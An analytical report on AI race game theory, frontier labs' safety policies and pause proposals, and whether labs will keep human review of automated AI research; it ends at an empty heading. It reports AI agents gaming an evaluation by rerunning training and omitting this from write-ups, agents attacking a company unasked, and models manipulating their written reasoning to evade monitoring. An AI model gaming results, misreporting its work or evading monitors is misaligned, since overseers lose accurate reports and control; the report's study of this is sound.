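In the two-lab game, making unreviewed work safer can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose cutting review carries a 45% risk of disaster, and better tools lower that to 25%. Without the tools, labs that trusted each other could both keep review, leaving a 5% chance of disaster. With them, both labs cut review, and the chance rises to 25%. If the labs didn't trust each other and had already cut review, the same tools would lower the risk from 45% to 25%.

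In their draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found this kind of effect in a richer model. Two states learn about a technology over time. Each can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the strongest version it can build. The strongest version offers the best chance of winning but the highest risk of disaster.

In one example, two states are only mildly hostile and one is ahead. If using the strongest version of the technology would cause a disaster more than about 20% of the time, there is an equilibrium in which neither state uses it until one has fully mastered the technology. If the figure is below about 17%, both always use it. Lowering the risk from 21% to 16% can therefore raise the overall chance of disaster. Below 17%, further safety improvements make the race safer, because the states are already using the strongest version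 and can't respond by taking more risk. When the rivals are more hostile, improvements start to help at a higher level of risk, because such rivals are already willing to use the strongest version.

Stafford and colleagues also found that a close race can be less dangerous than one with a wider gap. A state that is hopelessly behind may give up, but one that is only somewhat behind and hates to lose may cut corners because it has no other way to win. The risk can fall if that state catches up. In the public-information version of the older model, by contrast, a smaller lead always makes the winner less careful.

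### When regulation helps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to the question of review because it treats safety as steps that take time, such as getting ethical approval. In the model, a developer that skips these steps works s times as fast but has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to copy whichever approach is doing better.

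In a short race for a large prize, if every developer skips the safety steps, the prize arrives s times as fast, but each winner keeps it only with probability 1 − p. When s(1 − p) < 1, or equivalently p > 1 − 1/s, developers are better off on average if everyone is safe. But a safe developer gets nothing against an unsafe one, which finishes first, so safe behaviour spreads only if the risk p is higher still, above 1 − 1/(3s).

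When skipping safety steps makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers end up skipping the steps although they would all do better following them, so regulation helps. Above 78%, they follow the steps without regulation. Below 33%, requiring the steps would lower their average payoff. In a long race, where ordinary earnings matter more than the final prize, safe developers often do well without regulation, and developers are sometimes more cautious than is good for them as a group.

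Automation would raise these thresholds, so labs would skip review at higher levels of risk than before. In the earlier example of eight days of work and two of review, dropping review before automation made a lab 1.25 times as fast, which gives thresholds of 20% and 73%. After automation, dropping review made the lab 3.5 times as fast, and the thresholds rise to 71% and 90%. If experiments also need five days of computing, dropping review after automation makes the lab only 1.34 times as fast, and the thresholds are 25% and 75%.

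At 3.5 times the speed, however, a 70% chance of disaster is also acceptable under the formula, because Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. That measure may be reasonable for a failed product, but not for a disaster that also harms people outside the industry. Regulation could start to benefit the public at a much lower chance of disaster.

Han and colleagues also include developers who start out safe and then copy their rival's last choice. There is some evidence that people behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put participants in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, without knowing when the race would end. Their early choices, their opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe development, so personal taste for risk was not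 the only cause. Playing a game is very different from running a lab, but the result supports the idea that one competitor's decision to give up safety can lead others to do the same.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play a race of this kind. The unsafe choice had a higher payoff in every round, but each use raised the chance of losing everything at the end. The language models' strategies were more extreme than people's and varied less. Experiments with people might therefore poorly predict what happens if labs let AI systems make some of these decisions.

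### Races in which AI does the research

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which AI speeds up its own development. Three labs start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and race towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. By the end, the same compute produces research ten times as fast as at the start. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to use for research, while safety work gets a fixed 5%. A month of safety work lowers the danger at every later stage by about 8%, so slower labs know more about safety when they reach each new level of capability.

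In Gan's model, racing labs spend half their compute on research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the strength of competition to make the labs race at that speed. The model therefore can't show that real labs would race that fast.

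The model is more useful for working out what could make them do so. At that speed, an extra month of delay would reduce the total hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Without competition for the prize, a lab would accept the delay in exchange for a reduction of as little as 0.75 points, even though it is impatient and bears only part of the danger it creates. In the model, competition has to account for the rest. Gan estimates that competition explains 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

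Because AI keeps speeding up research, the second half of the progress takes only the last three of the 18 months, and Gan assumes that three-quarters of the hazard falls in those months. If that is right, checks matter most in the same months when a lab would lose the most progress by waiting a week for one.

Gan also finds that if one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so this achieves much less than a rule for everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful, since in their model a firm that credibly commits to slowing down should lead its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, the labs would also slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their research findings immediately, because none could then get ahead, but real labs keep some findings private or release them late.

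*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) uses a simpler game in which two companies or countries each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player that starts gains 1, and each start causes expected damage r to both players, so if both start, each gets 1 − 2r. When r is between 0.5 and 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by starting whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither did. When r is below 0.5, both gain if both start, and when r is above 1, starting harms even the player that does it.

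The result changes if a second start adds no danger, perhaps because self-improvement either always ends in catastrophe or never does. If r is above 1, it is then stable for neither player to start. It is also stable for both to start, because once one has started, the other faces the danger anyway and may as well take the benefit. Conitzer compares the players to neighbours who both like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. They might keep lighting candles because they always have, even after the candles become much larger. Similarly, labs used to pushing ahead might continue because each expects the others to, although all would prefer to stop.

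### Why rivals might cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, agree that competition can make companies invest too little in safety, but argue that their incentives can also favour cooperation. They identify five conditions that help, and each has a counterpart in the two-lab game. The first four concern the payoffs:

- Both companies gain a lot if both are careful (the 47.5).
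- Both lose a lot if neither is (the 37.5).
- A company that is careful alone doesn't lose much (the 19).
- A company that is careless alone doesn't gain much (the 60).

The fifth condition is trust, which decided the outcome when the risk of disaster after cutting was 45%.

Customers, courts and regulators can change these payoffs. A company that releases an unsafe product may lose sales or reputation, or have to pay damages. If these losses lowered the game's payoff from cutting review alone from 60 to below 47.5, a lab that trusted its rival to keep review would keep it too. Askell and colleagues think these incentives are weaker for AI than in most industries, because customers can't easily judge how safe a complex system is and some of the harm falls on other people. The incentives would also do little about a flaw that stayed inside the lab, such as a fault in the code that trains its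 next model.

Askell and colleagues also question how much a company gains by being first. Later entrants can build on the leader's research, learn from its experience in the market and face clearer regulation. AI development may also have no end point, so that companies must keep working to stay ahead. In that case, they would still have a reason to hurry, especially when they were close together, but losing a few weeks would be less serious than in a race for a single prize. Askell and colleagues say their analysis covers the more pessimistic scenarios, where moving first brings at least a moderate advantage.

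They add that people at companies may care about safety for its own sake, so models based only on profit describe something like the worst case. They warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can make them more likely to behave that way.

### What the models assume about review

Most of these models assume that more safety always means less speed, but review can save time. Suppose a lab spends two days reviewing the code before a 30-day training run. If the review prevents one wasted run in ten, it saves three days on average, which is more than the two it takes. A lab that cut this review would fall behind, and its rivals would have no reason to copy it. For small changes that are easy to undo, review is more likely to take longer than the time it saves, so the models fit those decisions better.

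The models also assume that safety work reduces the danger. This is less likely to be true when people sign off without reviewing the work, which still causes a delay but may barely affect the risk. Conitzer worries that people overseeing self-improving AI would lose track of what was happening and let it continue because the AI argued that it was safe. Competition could then remove the sign-off with little further loss of safety, because the protection was already lost when people stopped understanding what they approved.

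In most of the models, the risk is known, but Conitzer says nobody understands the risks of self-improvement well enough to call it safe. Misjudging the risk can change the outcome. If the real risk after cutting review is 45% but both labs believe it is 25%, both cut review, and each gets 27.5 on average instead of the 47.5 they could have had.

One lab underestimating the risk may be enough to make both cut review. Suppose one lab thinks the risk is 25% and the other correctly thinks it is 45%. The first cuts review whatever its rival does. The second expects this and cuts too, because its expected payoff is 27.5 if it cuts review and 19 if it doesn't.

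Uncertainty doesn't necessarily make competitors cautious. Tan (2025) points out in *The Suicide Region* that standard investment theory predicts delay when a technology is very uncertain, yet the United States and China have been speeding up their AI development.

Finally, several of the models give everything to the winner. Suppose that in the two-lab game the loser gets 50 when the winner's model works, perhaps because there are enough customers for two companies. A lab then averages 71.25 if both keep review and 69.5 if it cuts alone, so it has no reason to cut first. If it expects its rival to cut, it still does better to cut too, because it then averages 56.25 instead of 49. Both labs would therefore keep review if each trusted the other to keep it. If the loser got more than about 82, each lab would do better to keep review even if its rival cut it.

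## What the labs say they will do when safety and speed conflict

In the race models, a lab's caution often depends on what it expects its rivals to do. The leading labs describe their own position similarly. They say they will slow down if safety requires it, but that a lasting slowdown needs their rivals to join in. They also say that people still make the main decisions about AI research. Some of these statements appear in safety frameworks, which commit a company to particular steps. Others appear in essays by the companies' leaders, which mostly bind the companies less.

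Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are all voluntary, as Kahn explains in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). OpenAI used its framework to rate GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September, as its first model with a "critical" cybersecurity risk. Some commitments in Anthropic's policy depend on what competitors do, but the policy's terms don't necessarily apply at the other two companies.

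### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, the company plans extra precautions for the point when AI can automate its research or dramatically speed it up. Anthropic will consider this threshold met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
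- AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as before, automation is plausibly a substantial part of the reason, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

"Twice as fast" means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year, training compute triples and better methods make each unit of compute three times as useful, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute. Two such years are equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), which a lab would need to achieve in a single year to meet the test.

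Anthropic's test compares its current pace of progress with the fastest pace it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. METR's November estimate of a roughly doubled pace, mostly because of AI, puts the company close to this threshold. In July, however, Anthropic clarified that the threshold isn't met if AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes. A lab could therefore rely heavily on AI for its research and stay below the threshold, as long as its overall progress didn't accelerate and it still needed its researchers.

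In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like.

Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems, and training that conflicts with its published principles for Claude. It also plans to test its models for misalignment, strengthen its security, and publish reports on the results, with at least one outside reviewer.

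This plan doesn't require a person to read or approve each change to the code. Anthropic could carry out the whole plan while its engineers reviewed less and less, because AI systems would be examining the logs. A more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry includes code review as one of several measures a developer would probably need to show that its AI systems were not sabotaging its work. Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own.

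Anthropic also warns that by the time research is automated, AI systems might be doing much of the analysis behind a lab's risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. It therefore recommends very high standards of evidence and careful thought about whether AI could have tampered with the most important findings.

The human sign-off in the policy covers much larger decisions than merging code. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each report and decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and what development or release can follow. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The officer also approves relevant decisions about developing and deploying models.

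### How the policy treats rivals

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, kept an existing commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and added the first threshold for AI that can speed up AI research. In March 2025, Anthropic split this threshold in two, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatic acceleration. Its list of changes for 2025 includes none to how the policy treats rivals.

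The main change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as version 3.0. Anthropic says the earlier policy committed it to reducing the risks from its models to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same. The new one separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's reason is that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace.

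An appendix to the current version lists commitments that depend on competitors. In the first two rows of the table, "highly capable" means that a model crosses the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
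| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors who have or will soon have a highly capable model can make such an argument | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better precaution, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

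Anthropic does not commit to delaying when a close rival has weaker safeguards, which is the case that matters most in the race models, or when a rival is close and Anthropic can't tell how good the rival's safeguards are. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table doesn't cover, and in April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but it doesn't promise to.

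The first commitment works like the public-information model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a bigger lead allows more safety. Anthropic might have to delay for much of a six-month lead, but it might not have to delay at all if it were only one week ahead.

The second commitment could help rivals cooperate. In the two-lab game, each lab gains by being the only one to cut review. But if each lab has promised to be as careful as the other, and each would notice a cut early enough to respond, a lab that cut review would lead its rival to cut too. Both would be worse off, so neither would have a reason to start. This only works if each lab can see what the other is doing, and Anthropic's commitment applies only when it has strong evidence about every relevant competitor.

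Anthropic can also justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the risks that other developers' models already pose. The policy calls this marginal risk analysis. If Anthropic relies on it when the overall risk from the industry is high, it must report how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', what good it expects to do by continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must also approve the Risk Report.

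The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, had mixed views on the February rewrite. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI said it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow in practice. But GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

### The essays of 2026

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Anthropic says it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the development of the most advanced AI. It expects that it would do so itself if other leading developers did too, and if each could verify that the others had stopped. The systems for verifying this don't exist yet, and Anthropic says it will help build them. It says a credible pause would also need agreed rules on what starts it, what ends it, and who decides.

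In *Research acceleration*, one of two essays it published on the first weekend of September, OpenAI said it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, with AI that remained aligned with human aims. It also said it was making strong progress towards building, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that would choose its own questions and run experiments with less supervision. People could still direct an automated researcher, so building one is a different goal from reaching full recursive self-improvement safely. OpenAI has set a date only for the automated researcher.

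People were still closely involved in OpenAI's research at the time. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in the second essay, *An Alien Mind*, that the main challenge in automating AI research was keeping people part of the process.

Pachocki argued that labs should scale up their AI systems only as far as their confidence in safety allows. One of OpenAI's main ways to check on a model is to read the reasoning it writes out as it works. Pachocki said this method was becoming less reliable. According to Kahn, models such as GPT-6 Astra can manipulate this written reasoning, and models can sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any. Pachocki expected AI progress to depend increasingly on how well labs could monitor their systems.

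Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". This is stronger than Anthropic's conditional offer because it doesn't depend on rivals, but it leaves OpenAI to decide what is needed. He also said that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared minimum safety standards for every lab. He also wanted the labs' frameworks to become mandatory, with outside bodies enforcing them.

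His best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was that people would need them for defence, for example against cyberattacks by other AI systems. How fast a lab needs to move then depends partly on how fast everyone else is moving. Mowshowitz, in his own *An Alien Mind* (2026), objects that OpenAI is also choosing to move towards recursive self-improvement. Pachocki says the company could improve its models at mathematics research but gives this lower priority because self-improvement and automated safety research seem more urgent. Mowshowitz would prefer the opposite choice and blames competitive pressure for the current one.

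The following weekend, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable group could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

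Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about how advanced AI could go wrong. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could now greatly reduce the danger, if labs used the time for safety research.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, to check its safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, but it made no such commitment to limit its own pace, because Amodei saw that as a matter for the whole industry.

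*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, and Elon Musk all backed the call within hours. According to *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* (Kanchwala), Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing did not mean stopping.

At the end of November, Amodei went further by proposing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. But he also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. This is less favourable to a pause than the June essay was.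 The two could be consistent if Amodei doesn't expect the world to meet the conditions in the June offer, but then Anthropic is unlikely ever to have to act on that offer.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how smart AI can become relative to people, and they want developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before exceeding each new level of capability. They also say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, and that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. The limits would evolve over time, and Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That may be too harsh on the safeguards requirement, but a limit that can rise with each new model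 would not restrain a lab unless someone else decided when to raise it.

### When a lone pause would make things worse

The labs' best argument for waiting for one another is that a lab that stops alone gives up its lead to developers who may be less careful. It may also lose the money, staff and advanced models it needs for safety research, and the influence to persuade others to be careful. Anthropic says a single lab could pause immediately, but that this would achieve much less than a joint pause.

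In the two-lab game, the chance of disaster is 25% if both labs cut review. If only one lab keeps review, it wins 20% of the time, so the chance of disaster is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 25% = 21%. The careful lab reduces the risk by four percentage points, compared with 20 if both labs kept review. If the careful lab stopped work completely, its rival would be certain to win and the risk would be 25% again.

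Now suppose one lab is safer than its rival even when it cuts review, with only a 15% chance that its model would cause a disaster. If both labs cut review, the overall risk is 20%. If only the rival cuts it, the risk is 21%, as before. The safer lab now slightly raises the risk by keeping review, because the more dangerous lab becomes more likely to win. If the safer lab stopped completely, the risk would rise to 25%.

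With the other numbers unchanged, being the only lab to keep review raises the overall risk only if the lab's own risk after cutting review would be below 17%, compared with its rival's 25%. The argument against acting alone therefore requires both that rivals are careless and that the lab is clearly safer than they are when it is hurrying. A lab no safer than its rivals would reduce the overall risk by keeping review, although its own expected payoff would fall by about half.

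The game also leaves out some benefits of slowing down alone. A lab could use the time for safety research and publish the results, which would make its rivals' models safer too. The lab might also persuade its rivals to slow down at least partly, as the models by Gan and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict.

### Why every lab can make the same promise

Any lab can argue that it shouldn't slow down alone because its rivals are less careful. Suppose each of two labs believes that, without review, its own model would have a 15% chance of causing a disaster and its rival's a 25% chance. Each would conclude that being the only one to keep review would raise the overall risk. At least one of them must be wrong, but if both act on this belief, both will cut review.

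A conditional offer to pause has a similar weakness. If every lab promises to stop once the others have verifiably stopped, they can all keep their promises whether they stop together or none of them stops. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the offer alone whether a lab wants a joint pause or just expects never to have to join one.

These offers still have some value, because a lab that says publicly what would make it stop gives its rivals a reason to try to meet its conditions, and would find it more embarrassing to refuse if they did. Sincere offers could be enough to keep labs from cutting review in the version of the game where cutting it carries a 45% risk of disaster. They would not be enough at the original 25%, because each lab would still gain by cutting review while the others kept it.

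Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which it shows that responsible practices are possible and uses the market to spread them. For example, when new recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few recruits do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Some critics think the labs' strategies make the race worse.

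Amodei admits that this strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's rivals therefore copy its speed as well as its precautions, which he considers badly inadequate. He also notes that Amodei concedes the strategy still works, though less well, for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and still keep some influence.

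Trent is more suspicious, and compares the call to slow frontier AI development to a moat that protects the leading companies. A shared slowdown could help those companies commercially, since each would face less pressure from the others. Outsiders therefore have reason to look closely at the rules the labs propose. But the commercial benefit doesn't show that the labs' safety concerns are insincere, and a slowdown could reduce the danger even if they were.

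Besides making conditional promises, two labs have slowed some of their own work. OpenAI restricted work on its most advanced models in 2026 after its own safety incidents, and Anthropic delayed training its next one without waiting for an agreement. The argument against pausing while competitors continue is most convincing for a long halt, which could make a lab lose its lead. It is weaker for a delay of a few weeks, especially if the lab's lead is longer than the delay.

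### Promises about release and promises about research

Promises about release do little to slow automated research, because a lab can still use an unreleased model to build the next one. At the end of November, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It said it had also delayed the full internal use of one model and postponed the start of training for the next from November until at least January (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*).

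Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers models that only its staff use, and its Risk Reports must include at least any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. But Anthropic can start using such a model between reports and explain the decision later. If it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish a new analysis. If research were moving twice as fast as before, a lab would make what used to be 60 days' worth of progress in those 30 days.

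Outside review can also come late. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report before external reviewers receive it. Anthropic sends it to those reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have the external review finished before the board and the trust see the report, and that it may later require this.

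Anthropic said in a roadmap published in October that policies to prevent the release of dangerous models might need to be paired with measures on the speed of development. It plans to produce a framework for this by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Anthropic's most specific promise about internal research so far is a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes the rule as experimental. The two weeks give staff time to examine the new model before it affects its successor, but a wait alone doesn't ensure that they do.

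The delay to research would be shorter than 14 days, because staff could keep using the previous model. If the new model made research g times as fast as the old one did, a wait of w days would delay research by w × (1 − 1/g) days. A 14-day wait would therefore delay research by seven days if the new model doubled the speed of research, and by less than three days if it made research 1.25 times as fast.

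The rule would matter more if AI systems could build their successors very quickly. A 14-day wait before each model could help build the next would allow at most 26 generations a year, however fast the rest of the work became. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would allow only four to six.

The Straits Times sees the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a sign of the pressure on labs to balance safety with investors' demands for new models. That is plausible, but Anthropic may also want to try a short wait before adopting a longer one, and Amodei says the period could grow. If Anthropic is keeping the wait short for fear of falling behind its rivals, it should be more willing to lengthen it once they adopt waiting periods too.

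## The case that firms will keep human review because it pays

A lab might keep human review even if it never promised to, because mistakes cost it money. If review prevents enough expensive mistakes, a lab that cuts it will be at a disadvantage to competitors that keep it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an influential version of this case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change nearly everything because factories had to reorganise before they benefited much. They expect people and organisations to keep control of AI systems, and expect this work to take up a growing share of people's jobs.

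### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control

Part of their reasoning is that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be commercially worthwhile. They accept that companies sometimes race to the bottom on safety, as in American meatpacking, mining and steamboats. But they say these races happened because companies could leave workers and the public to bear the cost of accidents, and stopped once regulation made the companies pay.

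Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as an example of a market that punishes carelessness. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and became the leader. Uber sold its self-driving unit after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. Cruise, which had expanded more aggressively, lost its permit to run driverless cars in California after one of them dragged a pedestrian, and its owner later stopped funding the service. They think poor safety helped cause both failures. These accidents happened on public streets, though, and the company responsible was easy to identify.

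Narayanan gave a more technical reason in a 2026 keynote to machine learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* His team measured the accuracy and reliability of AI agents built on models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The team judged reliability by whether an agent performs the same way each time, copes with small changes in its surroundings, can tell whether it has succeeded, and fails in ways that people can repair.

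How much review an agent needs depends heavily on how consistent it is. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, so a lab could stop reviewing those. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, and the lab would have to check everything. None of the agent benchmarks that Narayanan's team looked at distinguished between these two cases.

Narayanan concludes that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without people. A lab's coding agents are general-purpose, so if he is right, the lab should let them make minor changes on their own and keep people involved in important ones. He also thinks that writing code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest includes deciding what to build and understanding the code well enough to take responsibility for it,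 and he expects this part to grow as AI takes over the coding.

The argument applies better to businesses that use AI than to the labs that build it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so the speed of development matters less. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* complains that people dismiss court cases, regulation and slow adoption just by mentioning competitive pressures, but it adds that this complaint is mainly about AI's spread through the economy. In automated research, though, development and deployment overlap. A lab deploys a new model as soon as its own researchers start using it, and no customer or regulator has to agree.

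Narayanan and Kapoor describe their thesis as a prescription as much as a prediction, and they don't claim that self-interest will be enough. Narayanan says preventing irresponsible uses of AI will take hard work in policy and politics.

### What a mistake costs the lab

A review pays if q × d × L is greater than C, where q is the chance that a piece of work has a serious fault, d is the chance that a reviewer finds the fault, L is the lab's loss if nobody does, and C is the cost of the review, including any delay.

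Suppose one piece of work in ten has a serious fault and reviewers find half of these faults. Review then saves, on average, 5% of what a fault would cost. If a fault would waste $9,000 of computing, review saves $450, roughly the cost of two hours of an engineer's time. For a $100 experiment it saves $5, less than the cost of the time an engineer needs to open the file. For a $100 million training run it saves $5 million, enough to pay a whole team to read the code carefully.

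But reviewing the code for the large run no longer pays if a two-day wait would cost the lab more than $5 million in lost sales or a lost lead, unless people can do the review while the machines are busy with something else. Close competition makes waiting more expensive, so it can make a profitable review unprofitable. Self-interest and competitive pressure are hard to separate, because a lab's estimate of what review is worth already includes what its rivals might do in the meantime.

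A fault in training can also cost a lab more than the run itself. If the program that speeds up training by skipping long documents gets into a main training run, the finished model will probably do badly on long texts, and the lab's own tests should show this. The lab then has to sell a worse model or train again while its rivals sell theirs. The lab can also trace the problem to a change that nobody read, which gives its managers a good reason to have someone read the next one.

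Once a model is on sale, its mistakes can also cost the lab money, because customers can leave or sue. Narayanan says many companies that rushed to automate their business with agents are now recognising the limits, costs and even legal liabilities, for example when an agent deletes live data. But according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, software companies have largely escaped the liability rules that constrain other industries, although AI developers may not for much longer.

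Insurers could act earlier than courts by charging careless companies higher premiums before anything goes wrong. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI and, for some of the resulting harms, strict liability, which applies even without negligence. Insurers would first need new methods for estimating the risks. This part of the case depends largely on rules and markets that are still developing, whereas a lab already pays for its own wasted computing.

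### What human judgement still adds

Review also pays only if people notice faults that the AI has missed or left out of its report. Epoch AI used InnovationEval to test whether AI could do a whole research project without people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the early results. The agents had to find an improvement to AI training as good as one that human researchers had recently published, without having seen the paper. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

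Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, where one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one AI chip. The agents had no internet access. They had to think of a new technique, implement it, analyse the results and keep going until they beat a strong existing method or gave up.

Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower and seems to have been copied from earlier methods. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar running times and counted only gains within the rules, the figure fell to 15%.

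When they got stuck, both agents inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the lucky ones. Their transcripts show that they recognised the reruns would have this effect. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own at all.

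This can make a useless technique look promising. Suppose a technique has no effect, and scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average through luck alone. Someone who reads only the agent's summary might approve the technique for a much larger run, but would probably catch the problem by asking how many runs there were. Epoch AI's researchers had to check each result, and Owen and Bye say the need for such checks undercuts the value of using AI for research.

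Newer models did better but still fell short of the original paper's results, even though they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. InnovationEval has so far covered only one technique, so agents might do better on others, but the misleading reports would be a problem for a lab even if they did.

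People may add less by approving the choice of experiments than by checking results. Anthropic compared next steps suggested by Claude with those chosen by researchers, only at moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, and another Claude model usually preferred Claude's. If AI became better than researchers at choosing experiments in general, a lab that cared only about profit might stop asking people to approve them. It would still want people to check the reported results, as long as they caught false ones that AI missed.

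People's advantage over AI at catching false results could shrink quickly. Owen and Bye call AI's progress exceptionally fast and say that recent models score far better on the task than models would have a year earlier. If AI becomes as good as people, labs will lose this reason to keep them involved.

### Amazon's extra reviews

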